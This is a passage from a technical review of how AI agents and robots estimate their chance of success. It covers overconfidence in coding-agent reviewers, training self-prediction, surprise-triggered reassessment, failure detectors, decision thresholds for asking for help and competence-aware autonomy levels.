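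All three models ranked tasks slightly better before seeing the patch than after an ordinary review of it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a patch anchors the agent, so that it mainly checks whether the code looks plausible instead of considering what makes the task hard. For example, before work began on adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on an exact internal name that would be hard to find. After seeing a tidy patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

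Such a review may also help little because the same model wrote the patch, and it may miss the same mistake when reading that it missed when writing. Kaddour and colleagues tested a related idea, that models favour their own work, by swapping patches between models on 25 tasks. The GPT reviewer scored GPT's patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but the Gemini reviewer also scored GPT's patches higher, by 19 points. Overconfidence appeared in every combination, so favouritism can't be its main cause.

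The evidence that seeing the patch makes estimates worse is weak. With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, none of the differences in ranking is statistically significant. The interval for GPT's AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the task and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Even if the patch made no difference, the earlier estimates would rank better for all three models one time in eight by chance, and more often if the models' results are correlated. Two of the three models were also less overconfident after seeing the patch. The safer conclusion is that reading a patch without being able to run it didn't noticeably help.

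Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates. For example, one patch to a library catalogue added a missing identifier to a list of fields. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success, but the bug-hunting reviewer found that a later function would still drop the field and gave it 25%. The patch failed. For GPT, though, looking for bugs lowered estimates by 11 points for good patches and 12 for bad ones, so subtracting a constant from the ordinary estimates would have worked as well. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more for bad patches, as they should in a useful review, but those differences could be due to chance. Looking for bugs also roughly doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

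The bug search was the best-calibrated method only among estimates made before or after the task, though Kaddour and colleagues call it the best overall. Estimates made during the task had a lower calibration error than the bug search for GPT at 75% of the steps (0.19 against 0.30) and for Claude at 50% (0.19 against 0.24). Neither model could rank the tasks by likelihood of success at those points. Their error was lower only because their estimates had fallen towards the actual success rate, and Claude's later fell below it.

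The models' estimates from before and after the task were all less accurate than always predicting each model's base rate of success. That constant prediction would give Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, while the models' best scores were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, respectively.

### Doubt that carries little information

In this study, confidence fell as the work went on, while Barkan and colleagues had found that it rose in the Sonnet models. In their study, the agent judged its own run as it worked, whereas here a separate agent reviewed the unfinished work. An unfinished task may look less promising to a reviewer than to the agent doing it, though neither study tests this.

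The reviewers' loss of confidence didn't distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Claude's estimates fell between the first and last checkpoints in 97% of runs and GPT's in 71%, but average confidence in successful runs stayed within five points of that in failed runs. Claude's estimates fell more in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points).

*Last Step Matters* found that agents rating their own chance of success became less confident as a run went on. Their average stated chance was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, while the actual success rate was 31%. The calibration errors at these two points, 0.46 and 0.34, equal the differences between the average stated chance and the success rate. That can happen only if stated chances are too high across the whole range, so a correction learned from earlier runs could remove much of the error. Predictions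 were weak early in a run and better late in it, whether the agent gave its number with the tool call, just before it, or in answer to a separate question.

### Newer models

The models in these studies are no longer the newest, and newer models are much more capable. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If an agent always predicts an 80% chance of success, it is overconfident by 45 points when it succeeds 35% of the time, but that overconfidence disappears if its success rate rises to 80%. Newer agents may therefore look well calibrated even if they are no better at predicting which tasks they will fail.

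OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro for flawed tests too, so some of the patches that Kaddour and colleagues counted as failures may have been correct. But for such errors alone to explain Gemini's 55-point gap after the task, the tests would have to have rejected correct patches for more than half of all tasks.

*Blind Spots* (October 2026) collected models' estimates of their chance of success before they attempted two sets of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands in a terminal. Every model was still overconfident. On the easier set, the average estimate exceeded the success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for the much smaller Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points because the models lowered their estimates by less than their success rates fell. These averages agree with the earlier studies on overconfidence, but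 they don't show whether newer models are better at ranking tasks by their chance of success.

### Training an agent on its own outcomes

Hathidara tried to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older language model, to predict its own success as an agent. The model worked in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. At each step it chose an action and stated its chance of finishing the whole task.

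The training makes use of something that reinforcement learning already produces. The agent attempts each task six times, and the result of each attempt serves as the label for all the estimates it made along the way, so nobody has to label individual steps. In one of four versions of the method, an estimate c in an attempt with result Y (1 for success, 0 for failure) earns the reward

1 − (c − Y)² + 0.1 × 4c(1 − c)

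plus 0.2 for stating the estimate in the required format. The first part is the Brier score turned into a reward. The training then strengthens or weakens each step according to

(Y − average result of the six attempts) + (step's reward − average reward in the six attempts)

so the agent learns to complete the task and to predict the outcome at the same time.

The last term of the reward keeps estimates away from 0 and 1, but it also means that reporting the true chance of success doesn't earn the highest expected reward. If the true chance is p, the expected reward is highest when the estimate c is (p + 0.2)/1.4. A step with a 5.7% chance of success, the average for the untrained agent, should get an estimate of about 18%. This fits the results, since the two versions with this term ended with an average stated chance of 16%, while the two that instead rewarded differences from the average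 estimate ended at about 8%.

Hathidara tested the agents on 128 new tasks. The table gives the range over the four versions, each trained once.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on tasks | 0.201 | 0.189–0.203 |
| Average stated chance, all steps | 0.475 | 0.082–0.163 |
| Calibration error, first three steps | 0.277 | 0.051–0.133 |
| Brier score, first three steps | 0.229 | 0.137–0.157 |
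| AUROC between tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| AUROC within a task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Success among the most confident 10% of early steps | 0.493 | 0.561–0.657 |

Most of the improvement in calibration again comes from learning the base rate, which alone would give a Brier score of about 0.16 in the first three steps.

Even without training, the agent was good at telling tasks apart, with a between-task AUROC of 0.825 in the first three steps. It was much worse at telling which attempt at the same task would fail. Over all steps, its within-task AUROC was 0.651, while counting steps gave 0.750. In the first three steps, where the step count is no better than chance, the agent reached 0.606 (interval 0.515 to 0.696).

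None of the four training versions reliably raised early within-task AUROC, which Hathidara had chosen in advance as the main measure. Training did help the agent tell tasks apart sooner, raising the pooled AUROC at the first step from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. In a check on 64 tasks, with the model always choosing its most likely next word, the untrained agent put its chance of success at exactly 50% at the first step every time, and it began to separate tasks only after seeing the result of an action.

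The method may explain this. When all six attempts at a task end the same way, the estimate at every step, from the first onwards, moves towards that result. The agent learns about the task from such a group but cannot compare good attempts with bad ones.

The training did not measurably help an owner choose which whole tasks to keep. Among the half of the tasks with the highest early estimates, the success rate was 36% for the untrained agent and 35% to 36% for the trained ones.

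Hathidara reports a more hopeful result from TextWorld, a set of text adventures. Early within-task AUROC rose by 0.07 on the tasks that could be compared. But the overall scores rose only from 0.476 to 0.506, from slightly below chance to about chance, and an agent trained only to use the right format reached 0.517. These results aren't good evidence that the agent learned to foresee bad attempts.

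### Alternatives to asking

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and these probabilities can serve as an estimate of confidence without asking the model for one. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread and is low when the model strongly favours one word. Hathidara compared entropy with stated confidence on recorded runs, using a separate round of training. The table gives the AUROC over all steps, including those in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

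| Signal | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance, untrained | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Low entropy, untrained | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Stated chance, trained | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Low entropy, trained | 0.660 | 0.399 | 0.430 |
| Step number and output length, trained agent's runs | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |

Before training, entropy was the better predictor in all three settings. This comparison is slightly unfair to the stated estimates, because the untrained agent often gave no number and Hathidara counted each missing one as 50%. On the steps where the agent gave a number, the estimates' AUROC was about 0.61 in ALFWorld and 0.62 in TextWorld, still below entropy's score over all steps. After training, the stated estimates were the better predictor, partly because training made the agent far more certain of its words in general, including on steps that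 led to failure. A signal that works for one version of an agent can therefore stop working for the next. In two of the three settings, a formula that used only the step number and the output length predicted success better than either entropy or the stated estimates.

Running the agent several times on the same task takes more compute but is more dependable. If each run succeeds with probability p, the success rate over n runs predicts the next run with an expected Brier score of p(1 − p)(1 + 1/n). The GPT agent in the study by Kaddour and colleagues succeeded on 35% of tasks, so five runs per task would give an average score of at most 0.27, which is the value if all tasks were equally hard. That is better than every estimate its reviewers gave before or after the work, and the same holds for Gemini and Claude. However, tests or a person must grade the runs. Otherwise, they show only whether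 the agent's answers agree, and an agent can make the same mistake every time.

Asking several models can't replace grading. For 87% of tasks, the three models in that study agreed before the work began on whether the agent would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the reviewers searched finished patches for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks, but 38% of those shared predictions were right.

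Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look for signs of confidence in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Barkan and colleagues cite work by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who fit a linear formula that uses the activations from reading a question to predict whether the model's answer will be correct. That work concerns single answers, but an agent's result also depends on what happens after it starts to act, and chance events at that stage can't be predicted from activations on the first prompt.

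Another option is to train a separate predictor on graded runs. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains one to estimate the chance that a run succeeded from the record of the whole run and the probabilities of the words the agent produced. Graded runs take a lot of work to collect, so the method penalises complicated predictors, which might fit a small data set by accident. Because the predictor needs the whole run, it can help an owner decide whether to accept finished work but not whether to begin. An owner could use a predictor like Bulut's outside one beforehand, because it used only the task's text and difficulty rating.

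When an agent states its confidence at every step, those estimates have to be combined into one prediction for the whole task. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares using the last estimate, the average and the lowest. For a run with estimates of 90%, 50% and 80%, these give 80%, 73% and 50%. Using the lowest makes sense when one bad step can ruin the task. The paper also tests two methods for improving such estimates in ALFWorld and WebShop. The method that reduced overconfidence had the lowest calibration error, while the one that made the agent reflect on its doubts had the lowest Brier score.

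Errors in the grades used to train a predictor limit its accuracy. If the grades come from tests like those in SWE-bench Verified, which reject some correct fixes, the predictor will learn to give low estimates to such fixes.

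## Revising the estimate during a task and after the agent changes

An estimate of what an agent can do can become outdated during a task, or after an update or a worn part changes the agent's abilities. Failure is the most obvious sign, but an agent with a correctly estimated 90% success rate still fails one time in ten. Revising the estimate therefore requires deciding how far to attribute a failure to chance rather than to a change in ability.

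### Bad luck or inability

Bayes' rule settles the question when the possibilities are known. Suppose a café robot's chance of clearing a table is either 0.9 or 0.3, and its owner considers both equally likely. The robot fails at its first attempt. A failure has a probability of 0.1 if the chance is 0.9, and 0.7 if it is 0.3, so the probability of the lower value rises from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.875

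The estimated chance of success on the next attempt falls from 0.6 to 0.375. Each failure multiplies the odds of the lower value by 0.7/0.1, or 7, and each success divides them by 0.9/0.3, or 3, so it takes two successes to cancel one failure.

The estimate changes much less for a well-tested robot. After 90 successes in 100 runs, an owner who began by treating every success rate as equally likely would estimate it at 0.892. One more failure would lower this to 0.883.

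That small step is right only if the robot hasn't changed since the record was made. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 1% chance that the gripper broke overnight, which would cut the robot's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.3. One failure in the morning raises the probability of a break to 7%, a second in a row raises it to 33%, and a third to 78%. An owner who averages over the whole record would notice the break far too late. If a robot with 900 successes in 1,000 runs breaks and then succeeds in only 6 of the next 20, its overall success rate is still 0.89.

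### Lessons that carry luck forward

Some agents built on language models write themselves a short lesson after each run and read it before later ones. After an unlucky run, the lesson could present a chance failure as a general rule. Nakayashiki (2026) tested this in *Lessons from Luck* with 256 invented tasks, each with two interchangeable tools. A log of at least 180 past runs per tool showed a success rate of 80% to 93% for the better tool and 50% to 70% for the worse one. One more failure should barely change an estimate based on that many runs. For a tool with 204 successes in 240 runs, it lowers the estimate from 84.7% to 84.4%.

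Nakayashiki scripted a previous run that used the better tool and assigned it a success or a failure. A language model wrote a lesson from this run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published method for storing agents' lessons. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the previous result and one note, and chose a tool for the next run. The note was the lesson, a lesson from the opposite result, an irrelevant fact, or an unexplained order to use the worse tool. Other trials started from a run with the worse tool. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers.

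After the better tool failed by chance, the models switched to the worse one in 11.6% of cases if they had the lesson from that failure, and in 0.4% if they had the irrelevant fact. The lesson added no observations to those in the log and the previous result. When the previous result was a success, the same lesson led to the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases, so its effect depended on the reported failure. After the worse tool succeeded by luck, the models chose it again in only 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact.

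Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. One warned the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand. The other used the same neutral wording after successes and failures and allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change. The table gives the share of choices that went to the worse tool after a chance failure, for the six models with a clear effect and for all eleven.

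| Model | Standard lesson | Lesson with warning | Lesson with neutral wording | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
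| All eleven | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched to the worse tool after reading a standard lesson drawn from the better tool's failure.

Some of the switches were reasonable. The effect was 4 percentage points in the half of the tasks where the log stated that failures were independent, and 18 points in the other half, where a recent failure might have meant that the tool was currently broken. Nakayashiki tested the remedies only on tasks where a failure gave no information about the tool, so an agent that learns to discount bad luck might also be slow to notice a real fault.

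### Simulating again after a surprise

An agent with a model of the world has more evidence than final results, because it can compare each observation with what the model predicted. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir's *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* introduced event-triggered outcome assessment, which uses this comparison.

1. Before the task, the agent simulates it, computes its outcome indicator, and stores the predicted distribution of each monitored quantity, such as its position, for every time step.
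2. During the task, it computes a surprise index for each quantity. The index is the total probability of all values less likely than the observed one, so a low index means a big surprise.
3. If the lowest index falls below a threshold, the agent simulates the rest of the task from its current state, using anything its sensors have added to the model, and reports a new indicator.

Suppose the model predicts that a robot will be 4 metres from its start after 20 seconds, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The robot is actually at 3 metres. The probability of being at least that far from the prediction, in either direction, is 0.046. This is below a threshold of 0.05, so it triggers a new simulation. A robot at 5 metres would trigger one too. Both results suggest that the old forecast may be wrong, but only the new simulation shows whether the robot's prospects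 have improved or worsened.

In the first experiment, a simulated vehicle delivered supplies to one of three places on a map with craters. When the craters stayed in place, a vehicle that assessed its chances once, at the start, did as well as one that reassessed after surprises. When the craters moved after ten steps, the reassessing vehicle made significantly more deliveries in 100 attempts. Its confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared.

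*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes tests on a real wheeled robot. It drove over sandbags that its model included, over sandbags that its model lacked, or towards an unexpected cardboard box. Averaged over 20 runs of each kind, its lowest surprise index was 0.91, 0.60 and 0.26. The same three situations were further apart in simulation, at 0.88, 0.16 and 0.08. (Anyone who implements the method should know that the paper's formula for the indicator omits a logarithm. As printed, the robot's confidence could never fall below 0.5.)

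Neither paper reports a false-alarm rate, but a rough estimate is possible. If the model's predictions are exactly right, the index for a continuous quantity is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.05 then causes a false alarm in 5% of checks on one quantity and 14% of checks on three independent ones. A robot that checks every second would probably raise a false alarm within a minute.

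The robots in these tests seem to have raised far fewer false alarms than that. If the predictions had been exactly right, the lowest index would have averaged at most 0.5. The actual averages were 0.88 and 0.91, so the predicted spread must have been much wider than the robots' real variation. A wide spread prevents false alarms but also lets small problems go undetected. The threshold alone therefore doesn't determine the false-alarm rate, and an implementer has to measure it on ordinary runs.

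False alarms also waste time. One check took 0.003 seconds, but a new assessment of ten simulated runs took an average of 46 seconds, for a drive limited to 60 seconds. Conlon and colleagues compared seven thresholds and found that higher ones gave more accurate estimates but used more computing time.

### Tracking the designers' assumptions

*A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) presents assumption-alignment tracking, which needs no simulation during the task. The designers list the assumptions that each of the robot's algorithms relies on, such as that camera images are up to date, that the wheels roll straight, or that only the robot moves. For each one, they write a small program, called a checker, that tests whether the assumption currently holds. Other checkers measure progress, such as average speed, and can detect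 problems that the listed assumptions don't cover.

Cao and colleagues turn these readings into a probability by comparing them with past runs, some of them under bad conditions. The robot finds the past moments with the most similar readings. For each one, it knows the ratio η of the time the robot then needed to finish to the time its planner had predicted. This gives

predicted total time = time used so far + planned remaining time × η

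Suppose a robot has used 60 seconds of a 200-second limit and its planner predicts 80 more. In the five most similar past moments, the ratios of actual to predicted remaining time were 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.5, which give total times of 148, 164, 188, 212 and 260 seconds. Three of the five are within the limit, so with equal weights the estimated chance of success is 60%. The method itself gives closer matches more weight.

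Cao and colleagues tried this on a robot in simulated mazes, on a simpler grid world with random movements, and on a real robot arm that had 300 seconds to arrange nine blocks. In the mazes, they added camera noise or distortion and altered the wheels' speed or direction. The rate of violations correlated with the time the robot needed (0.78 to 0.89). They calculated the probabilities from runs in two mazes and tested them in two others. For the arm, they used 30 runs to build the estimates and 30 to test them, and altered the camera settings in 20 runs of each set. In all three studies, estimates were clearly lower on average for runs that later failed than for runs that succeeded, starting early in the run.

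The experimenters caused most of these disturbances themselves and had written checkers for the parts they disturbed, so the results are weaker evidence about other kinds of faults. They had no checker for a miscalibrated or misplaced camera.

Cao and colleagues give no single false-alarm rate because the user decides how low the estimated chance must fall before it counts as a predicted failure. They evaluate the method across all such thresholds. Some individual checkers falsely reported violations even when the arm worked under normal conditions. These false alarms matter less because past normal runs contain the same spurious violations and have ratios close to 1.

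### Failure detectors for learned robot policies

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Designers can't easily list the assumptions such a network depends on, so researchers instead train a separate detector that gives each moment of a run a failure score. *SAFE* (2025) and *FailureSpot* (2026) present such detectors, while *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) uses signs of uncertainty to avoid collecting examples of failure.

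A score triggers an alarm when it exceeds a threshold, which *FailureSpot* sets by conformal prediction from successful runs. In the simplest version, the developers record the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and use the 95th lowest as the threshold. The highest score in a new successful run of the same kind is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so the run has at most a 5% chance of causing an alarm. A 5% guarantee requires at least 19 successful runs. *FailureSpot* varies the threshold over the course of a run because scores rise and fall even when nothing is wrong.

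The developers choose the false-alarm rate in advance, but that rate is guaranteed only for runs like those used to set the threshold. *FailureSpot* sets its threshold using tasks the detector has seen and then tests it on new ones, where the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures, so even a detector that produced random scores would satisfy it.

For this reason *FailureSpot* also measures how early the alarm comes and the detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failure moments it flags and the share of normal moments it doesn't flag. Balanced accuracy can't replace a false-alarm rate, because a value of 80% could mean that the detector flags 5% of normal moments and misses 35% of failure moments, or that it flags 35% of normal moments and misses 5% of failure moments.

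A robot should combine an alarm with its existing estimate of the chance of failure. Suppose a detector flags 80% of failed runs and 5% of successful ones. An alarm raises the chance of failure to 64% for a robot that fails in 10% of runs, but to only 14% for one that fails in 1% of runs, so most of the second robot's alarms are false.

### Reassessing an agent that has changed

After a software update, much of an agent's old capability model may still be correct, so its owner may not need to learn a new one from scratch. In *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (2022), Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava look for the parts of the old model that recent behaviour contradicts and test only those. Their example is a planetary rover that could collect a rock sample with its battery half full. After an update it needs a full battery, and mission planners who don't know this will expect too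 many samples.

A record of what the agent did can reveal new abilities. If the rover does something that the old model rules out, the model is wrong about that command. Lost abilities are harder to spot, because actions the agent can no longer perform don't appear in a record of successful actions. Nayyar and colleagues therefore have the agent find the shortest plan for a task and compare it with the shortest plan under the old model. For a half-charged rover beside a rock, the old plan has one step, collecting the sample. The updated rover recharges first, so its plan has two steps. The longer plan means that something has stopped working, and the suspected action is the one at which the rover first departed from the old plan, collecting the sample.

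The assessor then marks every entry about that command in the old model as unknown. It settles each one by comparing the same three options that QACE compares.

Nayyar and colleagues tested this on six standard planning problems with a record of just ten actions. The table gives the average number of queries when half the entries in the old model were wrong. The method that starts from scratch stops when it reaches the same accuracy.

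| Problem | Entries in the model | Queries with the old model | Queries from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 20 | 6.5 | 15.0 |
| Miconic | 36 | 7.7 | 32.0 |
| Satellite | 50 | 9.0 | 34.0 |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 11.4 | 40.0 |
| Termes | 134 | 27.0 | 115.0 |
| Rovers | 402 | 61.0 | 316.0 |

The savings range from 57% to 81%, but the revised models still contained errors. An entry stays unchanged unless the record contains evidence that it may be wrong, and a record of ten actions omits much of an agent's behaviour. When more than half of the entries had changed, the revised model was at least 70% accurate in five of the six problems. Starting from scratch eventually gives a fully accurate model, so it may be the better choice after a major update. Nayyar and colleagues do not say how large a change would justify starting again.

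Their method also assumes that a command always has the same result, so a single unexpected outcome proves the old model wrong. When outcomes are random, the assessor needs a statistical test. Suppose the owner of the café robot suspects that wear has cut the chance of a successful pick-up from 0.7 to 0.4. The owner could order 17 pick-ups and conclude that the gripper has worn if 8 or fewer succeed. With this rule, the owner would mistake a sound gripper for a worn one 4% of the time and correctly identify a worn one 80% of the time. Detecting a smaller drop with the same error rates would take more pick-ups.

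### Conditions that nobody modelled

All of these methods depend on a list people drew up or data they collected, and the world can change in ways that neither covers. Novelty detection measures how far the current observations are from anything in the agent's past data. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) applies this idea to assumption tracking by adding a second estimate, the probability that the first prediction is correct. This estimate depends partly on the average distance to the most similar past moments, because their ratios are a poor guide when even the nearest moments are far away.

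Novelty detection can catch a dim room, an unfamiliar object or an unusual combination of sensor readings. It can also react to things that don't matter, such as a new tablecloth, and it misses any change that leaves the observations looking familiar. For example, Conlon and colleagues note that a concrete block and a cardboard box of the same size may look alike to a distance sensor, although a robot can drive over only one of them.

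Even a surprise doesn't help much if the agent can't perceive its cause. Suppose a robot has 70 seconds to cover 10 metres, and its model predicts a speed of 0.2 metres per second. Fine sand, which its sensors can't detect, halves that speed. After 20 seconds the robot has covered 2 metres instead of 4, and the surprise triggers a new simulation. But the model still doesn't account for the sand, so it predicts that the remaining 8 metres will take 40 seconds, which would get the robot there in time. They will actually take 80. If the robot repeats the simulation as it goes, the forecast stays within the limit until 40 seconds have passed, even though the robot could never have arrived in time.

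When Conlon and colleagues compared thresholds, they avoided this problem by giving their simulated robot a sensor for the area that slowed it down. In tests with the real robot, the cardboard box carried a printed tag that the camera could recognise. Assumption tracking could cope better with the sand, because a speed checker would detect the slow progress and match it to past runs with slow wheels. A ratio of 2 from those runs would give the correct arrival time of 100 seconds, even though the robot had no information about sand.

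A fault can also hide failures. If a sensor in the café robot's gripper wrongly registers a can whenever the gripper closes, the robot will record a success each time it closes on air. Applying Bayes' rule to more runs will not lower its estimate until someone looks at the table.

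## Deciding whether to attempt a task, ask for help or hand over

An estimate of the chance of success matters only if it can change what someone does next, such as whether the agent attempts the task, declines it or asks for help. Israelsen and colleagues object that most methods for explaining an agent's decisions take its ability for granted, so the agent can't assess whether it should be given a task. The simplest remedy is to compare the estimate with a threshold based on the value of success, the harm from failure and the burden of getting help.

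### Two thresholds

Suppose that success is worth G, failure costs L, and declining the task is worth 0. An attempt with a chance of success p has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L. This is above 0 when

p > L/(G + L)

If a person can guarantee success at a cost of c, asking is worth G − c. The agent should then act alone only if pG − (1 − p)L is greater than G − c, which means

p > 1 − c/(G + L)

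This second threshold applies when the penalty for asking for help is smaller than the value of success. If the penalty is larger, asking is worse than declining, and the agent should use the first threshold.

Suppose that, for the café robot, clearing a can is worth 1, a flat battery in the middle of the café is worth −4, and getting help from a member of staff subtracts 0.5. Attempting the task is then better than declining it if the chance of success is above 0.8, and better than asking for help if the chance is above 0.9. The robot's chance of success is 0.78, so an attempt has an expected value of about −0.1. The robot should ask for help if somebody is available, since asking is worth 0.5, and decline the task otherwise.

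Both thresholds approach 1 as the penalty for failure grows. If the penalty is 49, as it might be for spilling soup, the thresholds are 0.98 and 0.99. An owner would need about 300 test runs without a failure to establish a success rate of 99%, so asking is often the only defensible choice for such tasks.

Helpers can also fail, so if help succeeds with probability h, the agent should act alone when p exceeds h − c/(G + L). With a helper who succeeds 95% of the time, the café robot's second threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.85. The helper can also be another machine, as in *ReDAct* (2026), where a small language model chooses most of an agent's actions and passes individual decisions to a larger model when its uncertainty is high. Here c is the extra cost of running the larger model.

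### What overconfidence costs

Suppose the café robot overestimates its chance of success by 0.15. Its estimate is then 0.93, which is above both thresholds, so it acts alone whether or not help is available. Without help available, it loses about 0.1 per can instead of breaking even. With help available, it loses the same amount instead of gaining 0.5, a difference of 0.6 per can. Over 100 cans, that difference equals the value of 60 successes.

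The same error does no harm on tasks far from the threshold. With help available, it changes the decision only when the true chance p is between 0.75 and 0.9, and each wrong decision results in a loss of (0.9 − p) × 5. If the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average loss over all tasks is 5 × 0.15²/2, or about 0.06. Halving the error would cut this average to a quarter of its size. The café robot's average loss is much larger because all its tasks are just below the threshold.

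Subtracting 0.15 from every estimate would correct this error, much as Claude Sonnet 3.5 profited from becoming stricter in the contract experiment. But the correction fails if the robot reports 1.0 for every task with a true chance of 0.85 or more, because those tasks then all get the same estimate, even though some have a true chance above the help threshold and others below it.

### When more tests are worth their price

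Suppose a new robot's true chance of success is either 0.95 or 0.6, and its owner considers both equally likely. Nobody can help it, so the threshold for attempting a task is 0.8. The average chance is 0.775, which is below the threshold, so without more information the owner should decline every task. But a robot with a 0.95 chance would gain an average of 0.75 per task, while one with a 0.6 chance would lose an average of 1. Tests that help tell the two apart could therefore be valuable.

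| Test runs | Successes needed before accepting tasks | Expected gain per later task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 17 | 0.36 |

Even certainty about the robot would be worth only 0.375 per task, because half the time the owner would learn that it is a bad one. If each test run in an empty café subtracts 0.1 from the owner's total, no number of runs is worthwhile when there is only one task to do. For 10 tasks, the first ten runs subtract 1 and add 3.2, but the next ten would subtract another 1 and add only 0.4. For 100 tasks, the second ten runs add about 4, so they are worth doing.

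Tests have no value if no plausible result would change the decision. For example, an owner who knows from thousands of runs that the chance of success is 0.78 gains nothing from another hundred runs.

### Competence-aware systems

An agent can also learn from its ordinary work when it should involve a person. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, proposed a planning method with four levels of autonomy:

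- no autonomy, where a person carries out the action
- verified autonomy, where the agent needs approval before it acts
- supervised autonomy, where a person watches and can override the agent
- unsupervised autonomy, where nobody is involved

The agent chooses an action and a level of autonomy together. Its model of the task includes the usual transition probabilities and costs, plus the cost of each kind of human involvement and the probability of each human response. If the agent asks for approval and the person refuses, the state stays the same. If the person overrides the agent, the next state depends on what the person does. The agent estimates the response probabilities from past approvals, refusals and overrides, then plans to minimize the expected total cost.

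A constructed example shows how feedback determines the level of autonomy. Suppose a person objects to a fraction q of a robot's attempts to open a type of door. The penalty is 0.2 for requesting approval, 1 for having the person open the door, and 2 for an emergency override. Ignoring any penalty for watching, supervised autonomy has an average penalty of 2q per door. Verified autonomy has an average penalty of 0.2 + q, since the person has to open the door after each refusal. Supervision has the lowest average penalty if the person objects less than 20% of the time, and asking first has the lowest between 20% and 80%. Above 80%, the robot should hand the door over without asking.

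Basich and colleagues define competence as the optimal level of autonomy for an action in a given state, assuming the agent knows the person's true response probabilities. Competence therefore depends on both the person and the agent. They acknowledge that a supervisor who underestimates a robot can keep its competence low even if, for example, it opens doors well.

An agent can't learn how people respond at a level it never tries, but trying a higher level could be dangerous. In gated exploration, the agent may propose a neighbouring level that its current rules forbid, and needs a person's permission before using it. The convergence theorem guarantees that the agent will eventually use the cheapest level everywhere, under four conditions:

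1. The person responds consistently to identical situations, apart from a little noise.
2. The pattern of responses eventually stops changing.
3. The agent keeps encountering every combination of state and action.
4. The person is willing to permit every level on some path from the starting level to the cheapest one.

The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. In the first experiment, a simulated robot repeated the same delivery across a campus with doors and crosswalks. After 150 deliveries and about 275 pieces of feedback, it used the optimal level in almost all the states it could still reach, and in about 90% of all states. The share of actions it took without supervision rose from 42% to 88%. Part of that rise may have come from the robot learning to avoid difficult places, such as a crosswalk with poor visibility. When the deliveries varied, the robot needed about 450 to use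 the optimal level in nearly 100% of all states.

In another simulation, a self-driving car had to pass an obstacle by entering the oncoming lane. It reached almost 90% with fewer than 60 pieces of feedback and eventually passed without supervision. It then received no more feedback, so the method would not detect whether a supervisor later began to disagree with its driving. Basich and colleagues left tests with real people to future work.

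A system can also converge on a poor result. A robot that can push doors but not pull them needs to distinguish push doors from pull doors. If it can't, a person's sensible answers look random, and the robot may end up asking every time. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that looks for states where no single response is predictable, then searches the robot's unused sensor data for a feature that explains the responses. For example, a person who approves opening half of all closed doors might be approving every light door and no heavy ones. In a delivery simulation, the method found the missing features and lowered operating costs, but it can't find a feature that the sensors don't record.

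### Asking for help with conformal prediction

Sometimes the agent can act but doesn't know what the user wants. If a kitchen contains a metal bowl and a plastic one, "place the bowl in the microwave" is ambiguous, and choosing the metal bowl could start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help.

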